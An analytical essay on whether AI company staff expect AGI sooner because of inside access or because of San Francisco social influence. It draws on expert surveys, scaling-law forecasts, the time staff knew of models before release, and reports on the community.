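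The 408 comparisons aren't independent, because someone whose middle estimate is high will usually give a high low estimate too, and one unusual group affects three of the six pairs of groups. So although the odds of 32 significant results would be roughly one in a hundred if the comparisons were independent, the excess over the twenty or so expected by chance could easily come from a few questions on which one group happened to differ. Only 204 of the comparisons include industry, and the total doesn't show which group expected faster progress.

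The questions also limit what can be concluded about timelines. They covered the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, the electricity that AI will use, private investment, sales of AI-discovered drugs and the number of adults who will use AI for companionship. Working at an AI company gives no obvious advantage in forecasting something like ride-hailing trips. A few questions concerned what models can do, including their scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but none of the three surveys asked for the date of AGI. In the interviews with 25 researchers described earlier, academics and lab staff differed over explosive growth in AI capabilities, which LEAP's first surveys did not ask about directly.

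The panel's written reasons show that experts differed over how far to trust hints from inside a company. Demis Hassabis had said publicly in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Experts who gave AI a high chance of success on the Millennium Prize question cited his remark more often than any other reason. Those who gave a low chance mostly didn't mention it, and the few who did dismissed it as corporate talk.

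### What a sample of twenty can detect

Statisticians usually measure the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual answers spread around their average. By a common convention, a survey is large enough if it would find a real gap four times out of five and would report a nonexistent one only one time in twenty. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people whose answers are equally spread, the smallest gap that meets this standard is

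d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 2.8 in the formula is the sum of 1.96, which sets the rate of false alarms, and 0.84, which sets the 80% chance of finding a real gap. LEAP's computer scientists include 41 professors. If these professors are compared with the twenty employees of the five companies, the smallest gap that has an 80% chance of being found is 0.76 standard deviations.

Based on LEAP's later forecasts of AGI dates, a gap of 0.76 standard deviations is roughly fifteen years. In spring 2026 the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 19 years. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the total variation in forecasts. If the same holds for AGI, experts' central dates also have a standard deviation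 of about 19 years.

The same reasoning applies to the other comparisons in the table. The counts for the second survey come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The years show what each comparison could detect if the institute asked those people for an AGI date.

| Groups | People in each | Smallest gap a survey would usually find, in standard deviations | Same gap in years |
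|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the five companies and computer science professors | 20 and 41 | 0.76 | 15 |
| All industry employees and all computer scientists | 76 and 76 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Industry employees and computer scientists in the second survey alone | 57 and 63 | 0.51 | 10 |
| Two groups large enough to reveal a five-year gap | 233 and 233 | 0.26 | 5 |

A five-year gap would matter a great deal to anyone planning for AGI, but LEAP has less than a tenth of the number of frontier company staff needed to detect one.

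Pooling the twenty employees with the rest of the industry makes the problem worse. Suppose the twenty gave an average date of 2028, like Amodei, and the other 56 industry respondents gave the panel's median of 2050. The industry average would then be only about six years earlier than everyone else's, and a comparison with 76 computer scientists would detect that difference slightly less than half the time. A direct comparison between the twenty and the 41 professors would almost certainly detect a 22-year gap. Murphy and colleagues did not report that comparison among their main results, and they acknowledge that dividing the panel into groups reduces statistical power.

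Their finding is better evidence about the industry as a whole. If people who work in AI generally expected faster progress, their answers would tend to lean that way on many questions, and Murphy and colleagues describe the differences between the groups' medians as small. So working in the AI industry doesn't seem to shorten a person's timeline by much, but these results don't show whether working at a frontier company does.

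### Who replies, and what they can't say

Of the 1,640 industry professionals the institute contacted, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey. The completion rate was about 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists and 11% for policy specialists. Staff at leading labs made up 18% of the institute's original invitation list but only 8% of the experts who answered the first survey. The payment of $167 a survey probably gives engineers at frontier companies little incentive to take part, and some employers may discourage staff from publishing forecasts.

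To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, which raised the lab staff's share of the results to 16%, so each lab employee counted as about two people. This works if the employees who replied think like those who didn't. If people with the shortest timelines were too busy to answer, or too worried about confidentiality, the weighting only amplifies the views of those who did reply.

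Murphy and colleagues report that weighting barely changed their results, but it couldn't have changed them much. If the other panellists' answers followed a bell curve, doubling lab employees' share from 8% to 16% would move the panel's median by only about 0.13 standard deviations, even if every employee expected faster progress than the typical panellist. The weighting also reduced the influence of another group that may expect fast progress. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those on the original invitation list. If both groups expect fast progress, the two corrections partly cancelled out.

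That imbalance matters for the community explanation because ties to Effective Altruism are the closest LEAP comes to recording a person's social world. The institute defined those ties broadly, to include people who work on AI safety and anyone whose employer had received money from the movement's funders. To discourage panellists from simply recruiting their friends, it asked them to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

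Murphy and colleagues mention that several panellists skip questions because they hold inside information. This is honourable, but it removes the very answers that would test the access explanation. If a researcher has already seen an unreleased model's score on FrontierMath and declines to forecast it, the remaining industry answers come from people who know less. Industry and academic answers could therefore look alike even if staff with access knew far more than professors.

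The institute also gives everyone the same background information and past data with each question. Murphy and colleagues warn that this makes the panel's forecasts less independent. It probably also narrows the gap between the forecasts of people who follow AI closely and those of people who don't, since a professor who missed a benchmark result will read about it in the survey. If staff have shorter timelines partly because they pay more attention to public evidence, LEAP will understate that gap as it exists outside the survey.

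### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of general AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator and completes nearly all freelance software projects of up to five days. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people in most domains, compresses years of research into weeks or months, and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match in 2030.

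The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid-progress scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. Superforecasters expected 14% to choose the rapid scenario, and the public expected 26%. The institute first described these numbers as the probability of each scenario, but corrected the text after readers objected.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 51% sure. The difference matters especially when comparing company staff with outsiders, because most of the panel are outsiders. Suppose an employee thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, and expects 60% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 5% to say so if it doesn't. Her best answer is 49%. A professor who expects the panel to react in the same way, but thinks rapid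 progress is 20% likely, should answer 16%. Their answers differ by 33 percentage points, although their own probabilities differ by 60.

LEAP's eighth survey similarly asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. An employee who expects AGI in 2028 might reasonably expect a panel of professors, economists and policy researchers to agree several years later, and would then report the later year.

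The definition of the rapid scenario probably hides some disagreement as well. It requires robots that can navigate any home and do many chores faster than most people, and self-driving taxis that can go off-road anywhere a competent person can drive. One panellist expected rapid progress in most domains but only moderate progress in robotics. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would need no robots, so an employee who expects it by 2030 could still choose the moderate scenario.

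### What changed by spring 2026

The eighth survey included AGI dates, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports a single median for all experts and doesn't give the industry respondents' date separately. The survey is still useful because it shows how people without special access changed their minds over nine months.

The institute asked in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of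 participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

In the first three surveys, superforecasters were somewhat more sceptical than experts, expecting less progress in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected a model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years before the median expert. Their median date for AGI was also three years earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters as a group have no known access to unreleased models, so public evidence and ordinary conversation were apparently enough to change their forecasts. This fits the prediction that outsiders move towards the views of company staff as evidence becomes public, but a similar series of forecasts from staff would be needed to tell whether the gap narrowed.

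The panel's answers about AI's impact also seem closer to the companies' views than its AGI dates do. In 2026 the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI would matter by 2040 at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). An impact that large is very close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Yet the panel's forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average and the other combines medians. Still, many experts seem to think that AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI.

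### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked a different set of people about similar scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final expert sample had 69 economists, 27 industry professionals and 25 policy professionals, and they also surveyed superforecasters and the public. The industry professionals came from organisations behind frontier models and from highly funded AI start-ups, but most of the analyses combine them with the policy professionals as "AI experts".

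In this survey, Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for the state of AI in 2030, which avoids the problem with vote shares. They also told respondents to consider what AI systems could do, even if regulation or slow adoption kept people from using them. A capability counted only if an AI system could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person does today.

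On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely. Karger and colleagues then asked respondents what annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) they expected, and what they would expect if progress were rapid. The growth figures are medians.

| Group | Probability of rapid progress by 2030, middle half of answers | Expected annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | The same if progress is rapid |
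|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7–20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 5–20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5–15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 5–25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI experts and economists give similar estimates for rapid AI progress but differ more over its effect on growth. If progress is rapid, AI experts expect annual growth of 5.3% by the late 2040s, while economists expect 3.5%. Even so, the disagreement within each group is larger than the difference between them. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth under rapid progress would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

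Much of the dispute over transformative AI may be about economics. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mostly from different views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views on how fast AI will improve. They present this as evidence against Cunningham (2025), who argued that people mostly disagree over whether such capabilities will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, a lab employee and an economist could agree on when AI will do most cognitive work and still disagree on whether it will transform the economy. Using an unreleased model would help little in predicting the economic effects, which depend on how quickly firms adopt new tools and what holds back the rest of the economy.

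This survey has the same weakness as LEAP, however. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 3% (147 before screening) completed it. Respondents were paid $100 an hour, but the survey took eight hours on average, which is a lot to ask of someone with a demanding job at a frontier company. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but not the AI experts, and they say the smaller groups' results describe only the people who took part. A comparison of the 27 industry professionals alone with the 69 economists could reliably detect only differences of 0.64 standard deviations or more. Combining the industry and policy groups lowers that threshold to 0.51, but mixes company staff with think-tank researchers who may have no access to unreleased models.

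### Missing people and missing questions

AI Impacts' surveys have the large sample that LEAP lacks. If a quarter of the 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 worked in industry, comparing their forecasts with the rest could detect a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. But AI Impacts samples published authors, so a larger survey would give a more precise answer about researchers who still publish, while reaching few of the people with access to unpublished results.

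Most surveys also question each person only once. Murphy and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to follow the same AI experts over time, in which Zhang and others (2022) and Stein-Perlman and Grace (2022) matched respondents to their answers in AI Impacts' first survey. LEAP plans to question its panel monthly for three years, so it may record some people's forecasts before and after they join a frontier company. But the panel has 339 experts, and few may make that move.

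The effects of city and of access to unreleased models are harder still to study. The institute weighted its experts by experience, age, gender, education, continent, type of expertise, ties to Effective Altruism and whether they worked at a leading lab. It did not weight them by city or by whether they had used an unreleased model. The institute wanted to describe what experts in general think, and continent was enough for that. Asking about unreleased models might also have put off employees whose contracts forbid them to discuss their work.

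Even with those questions, twenty people would be too few. If the employees of the five companies were distributed like everyone on the institute's original list, about twelve would live in North America and five in Europe. A comparison between San Francisco and London might include only two or three London staff, and their colleagues could probably guess who they were.

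## Records of what company staff knew before the public

Surveys have reached too few people at frontier companies to show how much staff gain from inside access, but records of particular results give some indication. Interviews, technical reports and leaks have revealed when staff and the public each learned of several major advances. Where both dates are known, staff learned one to ten months earlier.

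### What staff can see

Staff can try a model before its release, but they also have evidence that an outsider with early access would lack. They see the results of small experimental runs, which help them predict how a larger model will perform, and they know which expensive ideas failed. They can study how hundreds of colleagues use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. They can also read test results while the company's commercial models are still in training.

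Buck writes that companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff. He guesses that being a technical employee would close more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher like himself and the company's chief executive. Technical employees also have no direct view of rival labs and have to rely on rumour, as outsiders do.

If staff at every frontier company expect transformative AI soon, one company's secret can't be the reason unless it has leaked to the others. Otherwise, staff must have found similar results separately, drawn the same conclusion from public evidence, or learned the belief from one another.

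### Predicting a large model from small ones

Scaling curves are probably the most valuable private evidence, because they concern models that don't exist yet. Training a language model improves its ability to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it still predicts. Researchers train a series of small models, plot their loss against training compute (the amount of calculation used), and extend the fitted curve to the size of model they want to build.

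OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a published example. OpenAI used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The small models supply the three constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and tested it on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

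As a hypothetical example, suppose three small models, each trained with ten times the compute of the previous one, have losses of 2.59, 2.26 and 2.00. The first tenfold increase improved the loss by 0.33 and the second by 0.26, or 79% as much. Under OpenAI's formula, each further tenfold increase will bring 79% of the previous improvement. A model with 10,000 times the compute of the third one is four tenfold increases away, so its loss should fall by another 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, to 1.40.

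Few people outside the field care about loss, so OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) across problems falls roughly as αC⁻ᵏ, where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem 1% of the time and k is 0.2. With 1,000 times the compute, −log(pass rate) falls to a quarter, and the pass rate rises to about 31%. An outsider who tried the small model would see it fail 99 times in 100, while a researcher with the curve would know that one large training run could produce a model able to solve the problem.

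OpenAI's predictions had limits. The company sorted all but the 15 hardest HumanEval problems into six groups by difficulty and reported accurate predictions for most of them, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method also works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, so it can't predict an ability that none of them shows. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become less accurate as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

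The exam results were just as uneven. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4's rating was 392 and GPT-3.5's was 260, both below the 5th percentile. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. An employee who knew exactly what GPT-4's loss would be could not have worked out from it which of these tests the model would do well on, let alone when a later model would transform the economy.

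Companies also depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this training had become central, but that the field had no forecasting methods comparable to those for pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to compare training methods. With a stable method, they could predict the results of runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours from smaller runs. Different methods levelled off at different scores, so a company that knows which one levels off highest has an advantage.

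The usual curve for reinforcement learning is S-shaped:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the model's starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the flat top of the S appears only with far more compute than most researchers have, so many researchers use a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted past results almost perfectly. When used to predict results at higher compute, they were highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute, and less reliable for coding and planning.

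Predicting the results of a run twice as large is far less impressive than predicting those of one 1,000 times as large. Unless the companies have much better private methods, scaling curves for reinforcement learning don't let staff predict as far ahead as GPT-4's curves did. Staff could also learn of a slowdown from these curves before the public does. The simpler formula has no ceiling, so an outsider who extends it will expect steady gains long after a company with enough compute has seen its own curve flatten.

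### From internal knowledge to public release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Ryan Lowe, who then co-led the company's alignment team, said OpenAI had spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use. The model probably had most of its exam ability before this work, since OpenAI attributed that ability mainly to pretraining and found that the model scored equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after the human-feedback stage.

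OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of those seven months, using a version of GPT-3.5. Millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from a model that would have failed the bar exam, while OpenAI staff could already use GPT-4, which would have passed it comfortably. That access gave OpenAI staff a good reason to have shorter timelines than a professor that winter. Employees of other companies didn't have GPT-4, so their timelines would need another explanation.

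OpenAI's reasoning models took even longer to reach the public. Journalists reported in November 2023 that the company had a system called Q*, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Buck treats Q* as an early form of o1 and counts ten months of secrecy. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* describes a demonstration that had reportedly been circulating inside OpenAI for several weeks before the November reports, which would make the staff's lead over the public closer to eleven months.

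News of Q* leaked early, but outsiders couldn't tell how important it was. Reuters reported that researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a dangerous discovery, while a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. The Jerusalem Post, which carried the Reuters story, said that Q* could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students and that its success had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify this. The reported ability sounded unimpressive anyway, because OpenAI had already reported in March that GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of grade-school problems, although some of that set had been in its training data. Researchers were excited by how the new system reached its answers, but the leaks revealed little about that.

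In an interview after o1's release, published as Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three of the model's researchers recalled how their views had changed. Brown had long believed that a model should do better if it had more time to think. Lightman was less confident, and Akkaya had not expected the approach to work. Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, changed his mind when a model trained with the new method outscored all of the team's specialised systems. He also read its working and saw it notice a mistake, stop and try another approach, which he had not expected from a model built to predict the next word.

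The three worked together and still disagreed until they saw results, which supports the access explanation. But this is a favourable example because Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, interviewed the team after its project had succeeded. Other teams have presumably been as excited about methods that later failed, and venture capitalists rarely interview them about it.

For forecasters, the most important part of the secret was that o1 improved steadily as it spent more time on each problem. Before its release, many people thought AI might be reaching a plateau, because pretraining was becoming expensive and suitable data might run out. The o1 team knew of another way to improve models that hardly anyone had yet exploited. Brown said this meant that "the ceiling is a lot higher than a lot of people have appreciated". In the summer of 2024, outsiders had sensible reasons to expect a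 slowdown, but OpenAI researchers already had evidence against one.

It is harder to tell when company staff privately learned how to train models than when they learned about a particular model. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow at the same rate, according to a summary by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, followed this rule and outperformed much larger models. Since training compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by text, a developer with four times the compute should double both.

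Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the study's finding before DeepMind published it, though he gives no source or date. At the time, some outsiders read the study as proof that OpenAI had been wasting compute like everyone else. If Buck is right, some staff knew that AI could improve faster for the same money than published research implied, which was a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. They also knew that large models would need much more text than people had assumed. That would make a data shortage arrive earlier, which was a reason to expect transformative AI later.

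Outsiders could check the result afterwards without DeepMind's resources. Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with one of the study's three estimates of the scaling law and produced a new one that fitted the data better and agreed with the other two. Once a company publishes its data, outsiders can sometimes understand it better than the people who produced it.

The most recent delay was much shorter. According to Buck, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview a month after it began using the model internally, even though it did not plan to release the model. Outsiders had some idea of what the model could do, but couldn't try it on their own work.

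| Result | Staff knew by | Outsiders learned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling | Before March 2022, according to Buck | March 2022 | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Q* and o1 | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024, after rumours | 10 months or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Start of internal use | Test results one month later | 1 month |

The table doesn't prove that companies have become more open, because some of the apparent improvement comes from measuring different things. The GPT-4 delay runs from the end of training to release, while the Mythos delay runs from internal use to published test results. The typical lead is also probably shorter than the table suggests, because people remember these cases as important secrets, and most new models surprise outsiders much less.

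### Bad news and surprises

Companies have good commercial reasons to announce successes and few reasons to announce failures, so anyone who follows only public announcements will be too optimistic unless they correct for the missing bad news. Employees can see some of the unannounced failures, so their access should sometimes make them more sceptical than outsiders, as the theory of private evidence implies.

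Reinforcement learning may be a recent example. Buck thinks OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step agent tasks would not be enough for massive gains, and he would have liked to know this earlier. Some outsiders assumed the opposite, and Buck cites a scenario by AI safety researcher Josh Clymer that depends partly on large gains from more reinforcement learning. If Buck is right about the timing, an OpenAI employee should have found that scenario less plausible than Clymer did, and inside knowledge would have led staff to expect transformative AI later.

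The o1 researchers also described disappointments. Brown said that much of the research in the years before o1 hadn't worked, and that OpenAI's leaders kept funding it because they were convinced that something like it had to succeed. Akkaya joined OpenAI's robotics team because she thought robots were the way to reach AGI, and said she had been wrong about the path several times since. Neither said that these failures had lengthened anyone's timeline. If staff usually respond to a failure by changing the method they expect to succeed but not the date, their forecasts are less sensitive to bad news than the access explanation requires.

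Staff with inside access were also sometimes surprised. Buck writes that ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it. They already had access to a stronger model, so their mistake was about the public's reaction. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, was also much better than most people seem to have expected, including staff at American labs. Employees know a lot about their own company's next model but can still misjudge a rival's model or the demand for either.

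The release of o1 made its developers nervous. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI staff had debated whether people would be impressed by its mathematics or disappointed that it wasn't better at everything. He was surprised that so many outsiders understood why the effect of thinking time mattered. Lightman said that OpenAI also releases models to learn things about them that its staff don't fully understand, and that he had found it useful to watch people on social media discover what o1 could and couldn't do. Staff see a model first, but within days users have tried far more tasks than the company could, and some of what they discover is new to the staff.

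### Bets on release dates

Some people appear to have made money from private knowledge of what AI companies were about to do. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, users buy and sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. In December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information.

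In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee after investigating the use of confidential information on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes suspicious trades around several announcements. Hours before OpenAI presented its web browser, 13 newly created accounts staked more than $309,000. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts. It looked at each account's age, trading history and bet sizes, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. These signs don't prove insider trading, since a lucky gambler with a new account would look the same. OpenAI has not said what the dismissed employee traded.

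The most detailed accusation against an AI company's employee concerns Google searches, not AI. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with looking up the most popular searches of 2025 in an internal tool and betting on them before Google published the list. His lawyers asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

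Scholars have struggled to measure leaks like these. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) cites research that found hundreds of millions of dollars in anomalous profits on such markets, some linked to companies' private information. It examined 18 markets about the conflict between the United States and Iran to calculate how much information leaked into prices before an event, but only one had the data needed for a full calculation.

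If the suspicions about OpenAI trades are correct, some people knew about releases hours or days ahead. Employees can learn release dates without any special understanding of AI, because the company sets them. Nobody inside a company decides when AGI will arrive, so successful bets on releases don't show that staff can forecast AGI.

### Redwood's estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026 Buck got his figure of 2.5 months by imagining a choice between a job at a frontier company and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn in the next *n* months. He asked what *n* would make the two equally useful for making AI go well. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar, though he asked informally and would like someone to run a formal survey.

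He based the number on what staff know in three areas. He thinks their biggest advantage is in safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and deal with misbehaviour. He considers early knowledge of what models can do less important, since competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Knowledge of algorithms matters least in his view, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones, and outsiders can learn much about modern training from them.

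The estimate therefore measures how useful inside knowledge is for safety, not for predicting timelines. What an employee learns about character training might be very useful for safety but have no bearing on when AGI will arrive, while an internal scaling curve might matter much more to a forecaster than to a safety researcher. Buck also compares staff with himself, so his figure measures what a job adds for someone who already hears most of the news.

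Ordinary academics are much further behind company staff than Buck is. If time horizons double every four months, which is roughly the recent pace, a lead of 2.5 months means staff have models that can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long (2^(2.5/4)). If the best model Buck knows about can handle three-hour tasks, staff may be using one that can handle tasks of a little over four and a half hours. A professor who last tried a new model a year ago remembers one that could handle tasks of about 22 minutes, which is an eighth of Buck's figure and a twelfth of the staff's. He could close most of that gap without any secret information by spending an afternoon with the newest public model.

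The two sides disagree about when AGI will arrive by about two decades, roughly a hundred times Buck's estimate of the lead. Even a factor of twelve is small by comparison. Starting from slightly different points on the same trend can't explain such a large gap, so the two sides must disagree about how fast the trend will continue or how it relates to AGI.

Time horizons show how much more the speed of doubling matters. In May 2026, METR measured a time horizon of about 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate for an early version of Mythos. Reaching a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, would take 9.3 more doublings.

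| Time for each doubling | Horizon reaches a year of work | Same, with a 2.5-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | Spring 2029 |
| 6 months | Early 2031 | Late 2030 |
| 12 months | Late 2035 | Mid-2035 |

This shows which private evidence could matter, though it isn't a forecast of transformative AI, since a model might complete year-long software tasks and still be unable to do many jobs. Seeing the next model early brings the date forward by 2.5 months, while evidence that the doubling time will stay at four months instead of lengthening to six would bring it forward by about a year and a half. A lab's scaling curves, failed experiments and measurements of how much AI speeds up its own research are all evidence about the pace of future progress, and Buck's figure may understate their value for predicting it.

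### Automating the companies' own research

Defenders of the access explanation can accept Buck's estimate and still argue that staff have decisive inside knowledge of how quickly AI is taking over AI research. If better models produce still better models, progress could speed up in a way that past trends would not show.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have publicly backed a joint statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement adds that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. So the people with the best access think automation may be near, but they don't claim to know the size of its effect, which timelines depend on.

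The most widely quoted measure of automation is the share of code that models write, but a large share can translate into a fairly small increase in speed. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of the time in a research project, and the rest is spent choosing problems, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI wrote all of the code instantly, the project would still take 70% as long as before, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to save half of the project's total time, which is more than coding takes up.

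After visiting Anthropic, METR estimated that development had doubled in speed, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. If AI were the only cause, it would have cut development time by between a quarter and two thirds. That range is consistent with both very good programming tools and something close to an automated researcher. Staff impressions can't easily narrow the range, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

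Forecasters can also count a speed-up twice. If AI has made development at the companies faster, the recent growth in time horizons already includes some of that effect, so an outsider who extends the trend accounts for it without knowing the cause. An employee who extends the same trend and then shortens her forecast because research is now twice as fast counts the speed-up again. Knowing about the speed-up should shorten her timeline only if she expects it to keep growing, or if the fastest recent work has not yet shown up in any model that outsiders can test.

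Publishing the figures would settle part of the disagreement. Outsiders would no longer depend on hints and could ask useful questions about the measurements, such as who decided that a task counted as AI-led, how often a person had to intervene, and whether faster research had produced better models. METR's visit to Anthropic was a partial step toward this. But publication wouldn't show how much the economy would change once research speeds up, because no company has private data on that.

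Buck expects the companies' lead over the public to shrink in the short term, as competition forces quicker releases, but thinks it might grow again if AI lets one company pull far ahead of its rivals. That company would have less need to sell its best model and could keep it for its own research. Companies are also selling more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the model underneath. Governments could require more openness, though, and a California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. If a company kept its best model to itself for a year while time horizons doubled every four months, the public would be judging AI by a system that could handle tasks only an eighth as long.

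## Field reports on the San Francisco AI community, and comparisons with people outside it

Staff at frontier companies see some results months before the public, but they also spend their evenings among people who talk about AI constantly. Reporters who have joined them describe a small, sociable and increasingly rich group in which most people expect drastic change soon. These accounts help explain how the belief could spread, but they can't show whether the same people would have believed something else in another city. Testing that requires looking at people with only one of the two influences: those who use unreleased models but live far from San Francisco, and those who belong to the community but can't see inside the companies.

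### Houses, parties and podcasts

The community has had a recognisable centre since early 2023, when people began calling the San Francisco neighbourhood of Hayes Valley "Cerebral Valley". The Verge's *A visit to Cerebral Valley* attributed the nickname to the neighbourhood's AI start-ups and hacker houses, where programmers live and work together. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, described a costume party at a group house where guests tired of dancing could talk to a chatbot playing a sarcastic god in a room called the "Church of GPT".

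Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist, gives one of the fullest accounts in *agi (disambiguation)*. She spent her first two years in the city trying to ignore talk of AGI, until people she knew began "converting" one by one. One friend came to San Francisco to decide whether to leave a finance job for a frontier lab. Sun asked others to introduce her to the most convinced person they knew, compiled a reading list of forum posts and research papers, and used language models every day. She ended up thinking that AI really matters, though she didn't yet call herself a believer. Friends, shared reading and first-hand use all pushed her toward this view at the same time, so even she would struggle to say how much each contributed.

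People in the San Francisco AI community talk about work in their free time. Sun, in *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, reports overhearing an argument in a steam room about buying AI chips, and meeting a man at a book club who was ashamed that his OpenAI bonus would be only $300,000. The essay, from September 2025, is mostly about slang. An "NPC", named after the background characters in video games, is someone who drifts through life without making choices, and one sign of being one is not knowing that AGI is coming. The "permanent underclass" is where people without a stake in AI will supposedly end up. Sun says these terms are mostly jokes but express real anxiety.

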